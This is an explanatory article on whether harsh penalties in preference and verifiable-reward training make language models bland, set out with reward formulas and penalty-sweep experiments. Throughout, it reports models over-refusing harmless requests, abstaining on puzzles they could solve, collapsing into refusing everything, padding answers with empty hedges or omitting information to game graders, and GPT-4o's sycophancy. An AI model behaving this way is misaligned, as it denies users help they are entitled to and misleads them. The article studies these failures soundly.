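# Whether harsh penalties in preference training make language models bland and hedging

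## What is a harsh penalty, and what is a bland answer?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are then trained a good deal further, and much of this training uses judgements that one answer is better than another or that an answer is wrong. Users often complain that the resulting models are bland, meaning that they qualify everything, refuse harmless requests, agree too readily and write prose that all sounds alike. One explanation is the way answers are scored in training. If a mistake loses far more points than a good answer gains, a model may score best by committing to as little as possible.

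Neither "harsh" nor "bland" is clear enough to test as it stands. Both depend on how the training works.

### From predicting text to pleasing raters

A language model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict text from a collection of often trillions of word-pieces. All later training is called post-training. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) points out that pretraining has already shaped much of the model's behaviour by the time post-training begins. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example answers written by people. In preference training, which comes next, people compare answers instead of writing them.

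The classic case of preference training is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was trained. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and then rank four to nine model answers for each of some 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the language model produced answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

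The reward model rests on an old formula for paired contests, the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then the chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices that the raters made.

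A high score from a reward model is only a stand-in for a good answer, so the reinforcement learning has a brake on it. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model after SFT, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The second term is the KL anchor, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

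This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) put to use in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words: take each answer's starting probability, multiply it by an exponential of its reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that everything adds up to 1. By turning the equation round they could write the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities and skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains directly on pairs of a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ by minimising

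$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

When a program can check answers, as in mathematics or coding, nobody needs to compare them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards the model for passing the check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version. The model answers each prompt eight times. Training then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage, which determines how much the update raises or lowers that answer's probability.

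Most experiments that deliberately vary a penalty use this checkable setting. Each result may or may not carry over to preference training itself, where the prompts ask for essays and advice.

### Only the gaps between scores matter

*TruthRL* (2025) trains models to decline when unsure by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Lowering every score by one, to 0, −1 and −2, would not change the training, because training depends only on the gaps between scores. The lower scores are therefore no harsher, even though no answer earns a point and "I don't know" loses one.

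That holds for all the methods above. Adding 5 to both scores in the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't change the difference between them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point for their reward model, and they set it at the average score of the contractors' own answers. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal model under the KL anchor. In RLVR the group average shifts along with the scores, so the constant cancels there too. A reward of −3 therefore doesn't mean that an answer is bad, since every alternative may have scored −7.

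A reward of 0, like a reward of −3, can encourage or discourage an answer, depending on the rewards of the other answers in its group. In *TruthRL*, where abstaining earned 0, the share of abstentions rose over training in groups where all the other answers were wrong and fell in groups that contained a right answer.

What can make a scheme harsh is where the safe option, declining, sits between right and wrong. Rescale any scheme so that a right answer earns 1 and declining earns 0, and the cost of a wrong answer is the penalty weight:

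$$\lambda = \frac{r_{\text{decline}}-r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{right}}-r_{\text{decline}}}$$

Both designers above chose λ = 1. A scheme that never takes a point away can be much harsher than theirs: 1 for right, 0.8 for declining and 0 for wrong works out at λ = 4. A bonus for declining and a fine for errors are thus the same knob. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) turns it from the bonus side, and finds that it trades accuracy against wrong answers. The higher λ is, the surer a model has to be before answering pays. (Multiplying all the scores by the same number leaves λ alone, though under a KL anchor it does have an effect: doubling the rewards is the same as halving β.)

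A penalty loses much of its harshness when the model has no safe option. In a group that contains only right and wrong answers, dividing by the standard deviation produces the same advantages whether an error loses 1 point or 100. A uniform penalty may even make a model bolder. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that writes hints to help a second model answer questions about images. A penalty of −1 for every wrong final answer made the hints more assertive, because on hard images only an assertive hint occasionally corrected the answer. The developers kept the −1 for hints that turned a right answer wrong, but reduced the penalty to −0.5 where the answer would have been wrong anyway, which left room for cautious hints. The causal explanation is the developers' own, and they chose −0.5 from a small sweep, but the reported effect is the opposite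 of harsh penalties making models timid.

### Five places where an asymmetry can enter

Raters follow written instructions before any formula is applied. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is an open collection of human comparisons from Nvidia. Its guidelines reserve the strongest verdict, "much better", for cases such as an entirely correct answer against one with a major mistake, so one major mistake can be enough for an answer to lose by the widest margin. But raters can also flag an unwarranted refusal, and they weigh mistakes by their impact rather than their number. For example, an answer with the wrong date and city for the Euro 2024 final beats one that names the wrong winner.

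Rules for grading finished models are easy to mistake for rules used to train them. *REPA* (2025), a Russian-language evaluation, marks a chatbot as having performed poorly if it makes at least one error, but this rule is used for testing, not training. InstructGPT's contractors put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

The reward function is the most direct place to set a harsh penalty. A designer sets the rewards for correct, declined and wrong answers, and can change one of them while holding the rest of the training fixed. This is why the best-controlled experiments come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

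The harshness of a penalty also depends on how scores are combined. Many recent systems grade an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. Under a weighted sum, an answer that fails one of ten equal criteria loses a tenth of the marks. Yu and colleagues multiply the sum by a mask that drops to zero if the answer fails a single essential criterion, so meeting the other nine earns nothing. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), one confirmed pitfall likewise cancels all positive credit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) justifies such rules on the grounds that a model can offset a deduction by adding more material, but cannot offset a failure clause such as "delays urgent care". In that paper, though, the clause zeroes only one dimension of the score, and the dimensions are still added together. Whether such a rule favours caution depends on what it tests. If the essential criterion is that the answer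 states a particular fact, a vague answer fails along with a wrong one.

Weights in the loss determine how much each example counts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* trains its reward models with a scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which gives a pair more weight when the rater preferred the winner more strongly, so the instruction about major mistakes also affects the loss. DPO also weights each pair, with a weight close to 1 when the model ranks the pair wrongly and close to 0 when it ranks it correctly. Neither method treats the rejected answer more severely than the chosen one, but other losses, such as KTO, allow separate weights for good and bad answers.

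Lastly, a penalty can be harsh through the size of the negative updates, also called negative gradients. Every DPO step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. In RLVR, the balance between raising and lowering varies from prompt to prompt, even when the reward is simply 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If seven of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +0.4 and the wrong one gets −2.6, which is seven times as large. If only one of the eight is right, that answer gets the large advantage, and it is positive. So a rare mistake can lead to a large negative update even though nobody designed a penalty for it.

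### Six things that "bland" can mean

Abstention is the easiest sign of blandness to count. *KARL* (2026) tracks the shares of correct, abstaining and incorrect answers during training. The share of abstentions alone doesn't distinguish warranted abstention from evasion, so *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's abstentions that were warranted with the share of cases warranting abstention in which it abstained. Its method beat a fixed three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets without losing accuracy, so more or better abstention need not mean fewer correct answers.

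A hedging model still gives an answer of sorts, so a count of abstentions would miss it. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict this, listed the weight of the ball and the distance among the unknowns, and offered several possible outcomes, the last of which was that the pumpkin would be obliterated. The usual measure of hedging is the number of hedge words per answer, but longer answers tend to contain more of them. In a comparison set from *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), the politer answers contain 37% more hedges than the others but are also 29% longer, so the difference per word is only about 6%. A word count also doesn't show whether the doubt was justified.

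Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the standard example, in which a user asks how to kill a Linux process, meaning how to stop a program, and the model declines to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Test sets such as XSTest measure over-refusal as the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. A model with a high over-refusal rate can still answer factual questions with complete confidence.

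Output diversity is measured across many answers. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and compared them by how many distinct word sequences they contained, how much their meanings differed, and how often they contradicted one another. On summaries of Reddit posts, the RLHF model was much less diverse than the SFT model by the first two measures and no different by the third. On general instructions, the researchers found no meaningful difference, which they attributed to the measures being designed for short texts. Results about diversity therefore depend on the measure used. They also depend on other behaviours, such as abstention, because a model that abstains in the same words 16 times scores as very uniform.

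Low originality is different from low diversity. Diversity compares a model's answers with each other, whereas originality compares them with what other people or models have written, using overlap measures or judges' ratings. A model can have either one without the other. For example, a model that draws at random from a thousand clichés is diverse but not original.

Researchers can measure sycophancy, or agreement with the user, by asking a question with and without the user's opinion attached and counting how often the answer moves towards that opinion. Sycophancy fits poorly with the rest of this list because a sycophantic answer may not be cautious at all. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely agreeable, with hardly any hedging. Lambert recounts that it enthusiastically agreed with a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet.

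### The hypothesis and its main rival

The strongest form of the hypothesis is that post-training penalizes a bad answer much more than it rewards a good one, which pushes the model towards safe responses. For nearly every prompt, some response is seldom judged bad, such as a qualification, a refusal, agreement with what the user already thinks, or a familiar phrase. When the model is unsure, training makes that response more likely. Because this happens across a great many prompts, it becomes a general habit that appears even on questions the model could have answered directly. If this is right, raising λ with everything else held fixed should make the bland behaviours more common, and lowering it should make the model somewhat bolder again.

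The main rival explanation is that blandness has other causes and would appear under perfectly even scoring. Raters' preferences and instructions are one possible cause. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, which is different from penalising errors. Lambert likewise traces over-refusal to the data and guidelines that developers chose, and thinks blaming the training method is inaccurate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) finds that models of human preference favour structured answers in 89.5% of comparisons and verbose ones in 60.1%, and links such biases to features of their training data.

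The KL-anchored objective can also narrow a model's range of answers without any penalty for errors. If two answers start out equally likely and raters prefer one of them 54% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of 0.15. At β = 0.05, the value that Kirk and colleagues used, the exact solution multiplies the preferred answer's odds by $e^{0.15/0.05}$, or about 20, which gives it 95% of the probability. Real training only approaches that solution.

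Some evidence also points directly against the hypothesis. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. Training a language model with reward models like these should teach it to hedge less.

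## When does a penalty make hedging the best-scoring answer?

Suppose a model has a chance $q$ of being right about a question. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs λ, and abstaining earns 0. On average, answering earns

$$q-\lambda(1-q)=(1+\lambda)q-\lambda$$

and this beats abstaining only if

$$q>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

At λ = 1 the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and at λ = 9 only when it is more than 90% sure. Chow worked out the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call the cutoff, λ/(1+λ), Chow's threshold in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*.

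Abstaining is rarely the only safe option, because a grader may give a vague answer part of the marks. If a hedge earns $h$, committing to an answer pays only if

$$q>\frac{\lambda+h}{1+\lambda}$$

| Penalty weight λ | Confidence needed, no credit for hedging | Confidence needed, hedge earns 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30% |
| 1 | 50% | 65% |
| 2 | 67% | 77% |
| 3 | 75% | 83% |
| 9 | 90% | 93% |

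Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right and a hedge earns 0.3. At λ = 1, answering earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the model should answer. At λ = 2, answering earns only 0.1, so it should hedge. Hedging scores higher once λ exceeds 4/3. If hedging earned nothing, that threshold would be 7/3.

The first row of the table shows that even with no penalty, a hedge worth 0.3 is the best choice whenever the model's chance of being right is below 30%. So a model that hedges a lot may have been trained with a harsh penalty, or just with a grader who scored vague text generously.

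### What if the model knows which answers are shaky?

The example assumes that the model cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so every answer has the same 70% chance of being right. A model that could distinguish them perfectly would answer 70 questions in 100 and hedge on the other 30. It would earn an average of 0.79 per question regardless of λ, because it would never be wrong.

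Real models are somewhere in between. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on half the questions and a 45% chance on the rest, which still averages 70%, and that it knows which half is which. At λ = 2 it should answer the first half and hedge on the second, for an average score of about 0.58, compared with 0.3 for hedging on everything. Hedging on the easier half would score better than answering only if λ were above 13. The amount of blandness a harsh penalty should cause therefore depends heavily on how well the model can judge its own answers.

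That judgement also has to be accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of image classifiers, shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Similarly, a language model might be overconfident about medicine and underconfident about history. Under a single penalty, it would still hedge too little on medical questions and too much on historical ones.

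### Without a penalty, guessing pays

At λ = 0 with no credit for hedging, the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that guessing is optimal for any grader that gives 1 to right answers and 0 to everything else, because abstaining always scores 0 while at least one answer has some chance of scoring 1. A blind guess at someone's birthday is right about one time in 365, so its expected score is about 0.003, compared with 0 for abstaining. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

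Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way. They argue that developers tune models to do well on such tests, so a model that admits uncertainty loses to an otherwise identical model that bluffs. Their argument is mainly about tests, and they acknowledge that preference training has reduced some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions. But the usual reward in RLVR scores answers the same way these tests do.

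Training therefore needs some penalty, or some credit for abstaining, to favour honesty about what the model doesn't know. The penalty need not be harsh. For the birthday guess, any λ above 1/364 makes "I don't know" the better answer. Harsh penalties change the best choice only on questions the model would probably get right, where caution looks like blandness.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each test question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. A 50% target gives a penalty of 1 and a 90% target gives 9. (They list a penalty of 2 for a 75% target, but their formula gives 3.) Several exams have also penalised wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. If the penalty is unstated, a model has to compromise, because answering readily scores better when the penalty is low but worse when it is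 high. If the question states the penalty, one model can in principle get the best score at every penalty level by adjusting how readily it answers.

In practice, models barely adjust when told the penalty for a wrong answer. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. They told the models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 1 to 100, and let them abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the answers wrong. At a 10% error rate, a penalty of 100 subtracts an average of about 10 points per question, so a model that always said "I don't know" would have easily outscored them. If penalties make models cautious, they presumably do so during training.

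### Putting the penalty into training

In a 2023 talk called "RL and Truthfulness", OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that language models need reinforcement learning to learn when to say "I don't know", according to the technology news site The Decoder. He argued that imitation can teach a model to make things up, because a training example containing a fact the model never learned teaches it to answer without knowing. Examples of people admitting uncertainty can teach it the words "I don't know", but not when to use them.

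Yoav Goldberg (2023), a researcher in language processing, retold this argument and sketched a reward scheme: a very high score for a right answer, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. He warned that this is hard to get right, because the model may learn to say "I don't know" too often. The sketch gives no numbers, so the scheme could be mild or severe. For example, scores of 10, 2 and −6 give λ = 1, while 3, 2 and −6 give λ = 8.

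Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this logic in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on trivia and multiple-choice questions. A right answer earned 2 and a wrong one −3, while abstaining earned −3 in one version and 0 in the other. A random guess among four choices averages −1.75, so guessing beats abstaining in the first version but not in the second. As the questions became less familiar, the first model guessed more and the second abstained more. The penalty for a wrong answer was the same in both versions, but λ was 0 in the first and 1.5 in the second.

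Kang and colleagues' explanation is relevant to blandness more generally. A model that can't work out the best answer to each unfamiliar question can still learn a single default response that does tolerably well on all of them. They suggest that under reinforcement learning this default is typically a risk-averse response that avoids very low rewards whatever the question. A stock qualification or a refusal would fit that description. However, their evidence comes from questions with checkable answers.

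In actual preference training, nobody sets λ directly. It follows from the scores that the reward model learns. If raters prefer a right answer to a hedge 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry gap between the two is 1. If they prefer the hedge to a wrong answer 95% of the time, that gap is 2.9, so λ is also about 2.9 and the model should answer only when it is at least 74% sure. According to The Decoder, Schulman complained that a reward model trained on rankings predicts which answer is better but gives no effective signal of how much better. The Bradley-Terry gap measures how consistently raters agree, so a trivial slip that every rater notices can be penalized more than a serious error that most of them miss.

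### Training can miss the threshold

Chow's threshold describes the policy with the highest score, but training may not find it. Che and colleagues analyse a model that first decides whether to answer and is trained with a penalty for errors and a KL anchor. If the model could adjust this decision separately for every prompt, it would settle close to the threshold. But the same parameters control the decision for every prompt, so when answering everything loses points on average, training pushes the model towards abstaining on all prompts, including some that it can solve.

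In their analysis, the KL anchor fails to prevent this because, as the chance of answering approaches zero, the forces of the reward and the anchor shrink by the same factor. The model drifts towards refusing everything while its average reward rises from below zero to zero, which looks like progress on a chart. The proofs cover simplified models and not the ordinary transformers behind most language models, but Che and colleagues also saw small language models stop answering questions they could still solve within the first ten training steps. This is a concrete way for caution to spread from questions where it raises the score to questions where it doesn't, which must happen for the hypothesis to hold.

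The same analysis contains a surprise in the other direction. Suppose that seven of eight sampled responses abstain and one answers. After division by the group's standard deviation, that answer gets an advantage of +2.6 if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, whatever the designer chose for λ. Once answers have become this rare, training behaves as if λ were 1. At a nominal λ of 4.5 the model ought to need 82% confidence, but these updates push it to answer at anything above 50%. (Che and colleagues' remedy is to make the model always answer and state its confidence, and to score that statement separately.)

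### Warranted doubt and empty hedging

An "I don't know" is warranted when the model's chance of being right is too low for the stakes. Hedging is empty when the model is vague about a question it could have answered, or when its vagueness leaves out what it does know. Kalai and colleagues contrast two answers to a question about a birthday, the bluff "September 30" and the hedge "Sometime in autumn". The hedge is useful and deserves more credit than a remark that birthdays can be hard to verify.

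In another experiment, this time with SFT, Kang and colleagues trained one model to say "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions. They trained a second model with equally many "I don't know" labels, but assigned them regardless of what the model knew. The first model abstained more as questions became less familiar, while the second abstained at about the same rate throughout. The second model's abstentions therefore didn't indicate whether a question was unfamiliar to it.

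For long answers, whether leaving out claims scores best depends heavily on how the grader counts. A common method splits an answer into separate claims and checks each one. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) points out that such methods score the claims a model includes, but not what a rich answer should contain. Suppose a model has one claim that is 99% likely to be true and nine that are each 90% likely. If the score is the share of claims that are true, the model gets the highest expected score by stating only the first, even without a harsh penalty. If each true claim instead earned 1 point and each false one lost λ points, stating all ten would give the highest expected score for any λ below 9.

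All-or-nothing grading is worse for detail. Kalai and colleagues fit long answers into their framework by counting an answer as an error if it contains even one falsehood, though they say degrees of error would be more natural. If an answer makes 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 36%. At λ = 1 the model should therefore abstain or say less, even though it has good reason to believe each claim.

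*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this kind of evasion in training. Models rewarded for avoiding false statements learned to put less information into their answers, and the developers had to add countermeasures. The paper also reports that teaching models to refuse unanswerable questions was straightforward and did not hurt performance on other tasks. This is some evidence that warranted abstention can be separated from empty hedging in training as well as in theory.

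One countermeasure is to penalize vagueness. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to describe images, and its developers worried that a model could exploit the judge by hedging systematically. Each description gets a quota of free hedges that depends on its length. Every further hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges leave 61% of it. In the earlier example, this would reduce the value of hedging from 0.3 to 0.18, and a definite answer would score best until λ = 1.7 instead of 1.3. The developers chose the size of the discount without tuning it, and it also penalizes justified hedges beyond the quota.

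### Stories and other work without a right answer

A story has no correct answer, so there is no $q$ to compare with a threshold. Caution can still pay if the training marks down rewards that are uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, work out how such a markdown should look. Their concern is that language models find answers that the reward model overrates. As a defence, they replace the single score with a distribution of scores, which could come from several reward models. They then imagine an adversary who can shift this distribution towards low scores, but pays β times the KL divergence for doing so. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the worst case is

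$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

If β is 0.5, an unusual story with a mean score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 scores 0 after the markdown, while an ordinary one with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores 0.66. If both were equally likely before training, the exact solution under the KL anchor would give the unusual story 65% of their combined probability without the markdown and 21% with it.

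These numbers are an illustration, and Hahami and colleagues offer theory, with no experiment on creative writing. The result also depends heavily on β. Above β = 1.6, the unusual story scores higher again. At 0.05, the value in Kirk and colleagues' experiments, the unusual story would score −9, though Hahami and colleagues warn that at small β the formula can give a score below the lowest from any of the reward models. They use one β for both the adversary and the KL anchor for simplicity, but say the two can differ. They also derive a second rule, from different assumptions, that adds the variance term instead of subtracting it. Under that rule, the unusual story would score 2.0 and the ordinary one 0.74.

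Pessimism is easier to justify in factual writing than in fiction. Kang and colleagues built reward models that avoid overrating unfamiliar material, and training with them produced more factual biographies and plot summaries than training with standard reward models. Giving a low score to an unfamiliar claim about a real person may well prevent a falsehood, a benefit that doesn't apply to fiction.

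Ordinary preference training gives each answer a single score and maximises the average, so it doesn't penalise variance itself. An unusual story loses to a safe one only if its bad outcomes pull its average below the safe story's, which can happen when losses count more than gains. Suppose an unusual story is equally likely to gain or lose a point, and a safe one always scores 0. If gains and losses count equally, both average 0. If losses count double, the unusual story averages −0.5 and the safe one scores higher.

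## What happens when the penalty is turned up?

Several groups have used RLVR to train copies of the same model at different values of λ, on puzzles, mathematics and factual questions with checkable answers. They counted abstentions, which are only one of the behaviours people call bland, and none of them asked the models for essays or advice.

### Logic puzzles at six penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues, who had found that leading models barely react to a stated penalty, also put the penalty into training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 80,000 puzzles about an island where some people always tell the truth and the rest always lie. In each puzzle, the model reads what five to seven islanders say about each other and has to work out who is lying. The team trained separate copies with the penalty, λ, set to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10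 and 20. Almost everything else stayed the same, though the penalty for a malformed or overlong response also rose with λ.

At λ = 0 the model hardly ever abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. At λ = 1 it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. Over all puzzles it got 77.5% right, abstained on 19.5% and got 3% wrong. (The paper's summary gives the error rate as below 2%.) A penalty no larger than the reward therefore removed most of the errors, but it also lowered the share of right answers by six or seven percentage points. The pattern was similar at λ = 2 and 5, with abstention concentrated on the hard puzzles.

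The run at λ = 10 was much less smooth. Around step 80 of 312, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300 this had fallen back to 10%, while abstention on the hard puzzles stayed above 95% throughout. Mohamadi and colleagues take the recovery as evidence that the model had kept its ability and was still learning when to abstain. But a developer who stopped training at step 80 would have had a model that declined nearly every puzzle.

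The main text reports that at λ = 20 the model collapsed into abstaining on every question, although the caption to the training curves mentions only lower coverage, meaning fewer questions answered. If the collapse was total, the incentive alone doesn't explain it, because training missed a much better policy that was available. When the team scored the λ = 10 model by the λ = 20 rule, it earned an average of 0.559 points per puzzle, while a model that always abstains earns 0.

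### The same penalty in mathematics and medicine

The team repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems.

| Penalty weight λ | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.25% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.05% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% |

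Going from λ = 0 to λ = 1 nearly halved the errors and lost less than one percentage point of right answers. Going from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 percentage points of errors but lost 19 of right answers, or nearly eight right answers for each mistake avoided. That trade improves the score under the λ = 10 rule, which deducts ten points per mistake, but would lower it under the λ = 5 rule. Most of the loss in usefulness therefore comes at the top of the range, because the scoring rule there rewards giving up many right answers to avoid a few mistakes.

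Mohamadi and colleagues also checked whether the models abstained on the right problems. They took the problems on which each penalised model usually abstained and checked how often the unpenalised λ = 0 model got them right. The λ = 1 model usually abstained on 154 problems, and the λ = 0 model got about a third of its attempts at these right. The λ = 10 model usually abstained on 878 problems, and the λ = 0 model got 75% of its attempts at these right. A user would reasonably call the λ = 10 model overcautious. Under its scoring rule, though, a model should answer only when it is at least 91% confident, and answering those 878 problems at 75% accuracy would have lost many points.

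The same λ can produce very different amounts of caution. A third set of runs used multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, which Qwen3-1.7B got right only about half the time without a penalty. At λ = 5 it abstained on 93% of the questions, compared with 13% for the mathematics model at the same penalty. At λ = 10 it abstained on 99.6%. Here abstaining on almost everything does look like the best available policy, because the λ = 5 medical model would have lost about three points per hundred questions under the λ = 10 scoring rule. A company that applied one penalty everywhere would get a model that answers most questions in its strong subjects but abstains on nearly all of them in its weak ones.

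The models could still solve puzzles that they had abstained on. When the team repeated a puzzle each time the λ = 1 model abstained, up to 64 times, the share of puzzles it got right rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. On one puzzle that the λ = 0 model always solved, the λ = 10 model followed the same reasoning, found the same contradiction, and then wrote that it was stuck. The team read 44 abstentions closely. In 59% of them, the model gave lack of time or effort as the reason ("this is taking too long"), and in 23% it said the puzzle was too hard. The wording was similar whether the model had avoided an error or given up on a solvable puzzle, so a user could not have told the two apart.

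The team also trained a single model on MATH with a penalty that varied between 0 and 10 and was stated in each prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models. A model trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average, did slightly better than this one. So the model mostly learned one level of caution for all prompts. If preference training works similarly, harsh penalties for mistakes on some prompts could make a model more cautious on others, but nobody has tested that here.

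### How a penalty can silence a model

Che and colleagues offer an explanation for collapses like the one at λ = 20. They picture the choice between answering and abstaining as a gate, which the model passes through before it writes anything else. It answers with probability σ(v), where v is a number that training can raise or lower. Let m stand for the average score from answering, $(1+\lambda)q-\lambda$. If each prompt had its own v, training would change it in proportion to

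$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[\,m-\beta(v-v_0)\,\big]$$

The term m inside the brackets is the push from the reward, which is upwards if answering gets more reward than not answering and downwards if it gets less. The other term is the KL anchor, which pulls v back towards its starting value $v_0$. Both are multiplied by σ′(v), the slope of the logistic curve, which equals σ(v)(1 − σ(v)). This slope is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time.

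The anchor's pull grows in proportion to how far v has fallen, while σ′(v) shrinks exponentially. With β = 0.001 and m = −0.5, the two terms in the brackets balance only when v has fallen by 500, which shrinks the odds of answering by a factor of $e^{500}$. Long before that, σ′(v) is so close to zero that neither the reward nor the anchor moves the model noticeably.

This does no harm on questions that aren't worth answering, since the model should abstain there anyway. It does harm when one setting of the gate serves every question. Suppose 80% of the training questions have a 25% chance of a right answer, 20% have a 95% chance, and the penalty λ is 4.5. Answering a hard question loses 3.1 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.7. Since there are also four times as many hard questions, they push the gate down about 17 times as strongly as the easy ones push it up. The gate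 then closes on every question, including the easy ones the model should answer.

In their analysis, models collapse only when four conditions hold. Answering everything must lose points on average, and the model must be able to abstain during training. The prompts must also share the internal signal that controls the gate, and this signal must be bounded, so that the model can't quickly lift the easy questions far above the rest.

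A stronger anchor would help in principle. For a model that starts out answering 88% of questions, they calculate that total abstention beats the starting model whenever β is below about 0.12, and they put the usual range of β at 0.001 to 0.05. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would also work, because it would then grow without limit as the chance of answering approaches zero, but RLHF doesn't measure it that way.

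### Testing the collapse on questions the model can answer

To test this, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short trivia questions at λ = 4.5. They chose the mix of questions so that the model would lose points: 80% were hard questions, which it got right 15% to 35% of the time, and 20% were easy ones, which it got right at least 90% of the time. They restricted the model's first word-piece to two options, one for answering and one for refusing, which let them read the exact probability of answering instead of estimating it from samples.

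On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. To check whether the model had simply got worse, the team forced it at several points to answer each question 256 times, and it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

They then repeated each run with the hard questions removed from the reward signal but still counted towards the KL anchor. In all three control runs, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000. The penalties on hard questions had therefore caused the model to stop answering easy ones. This is the clearest experimental example so far of caution spreading to questions where it has no benefit.

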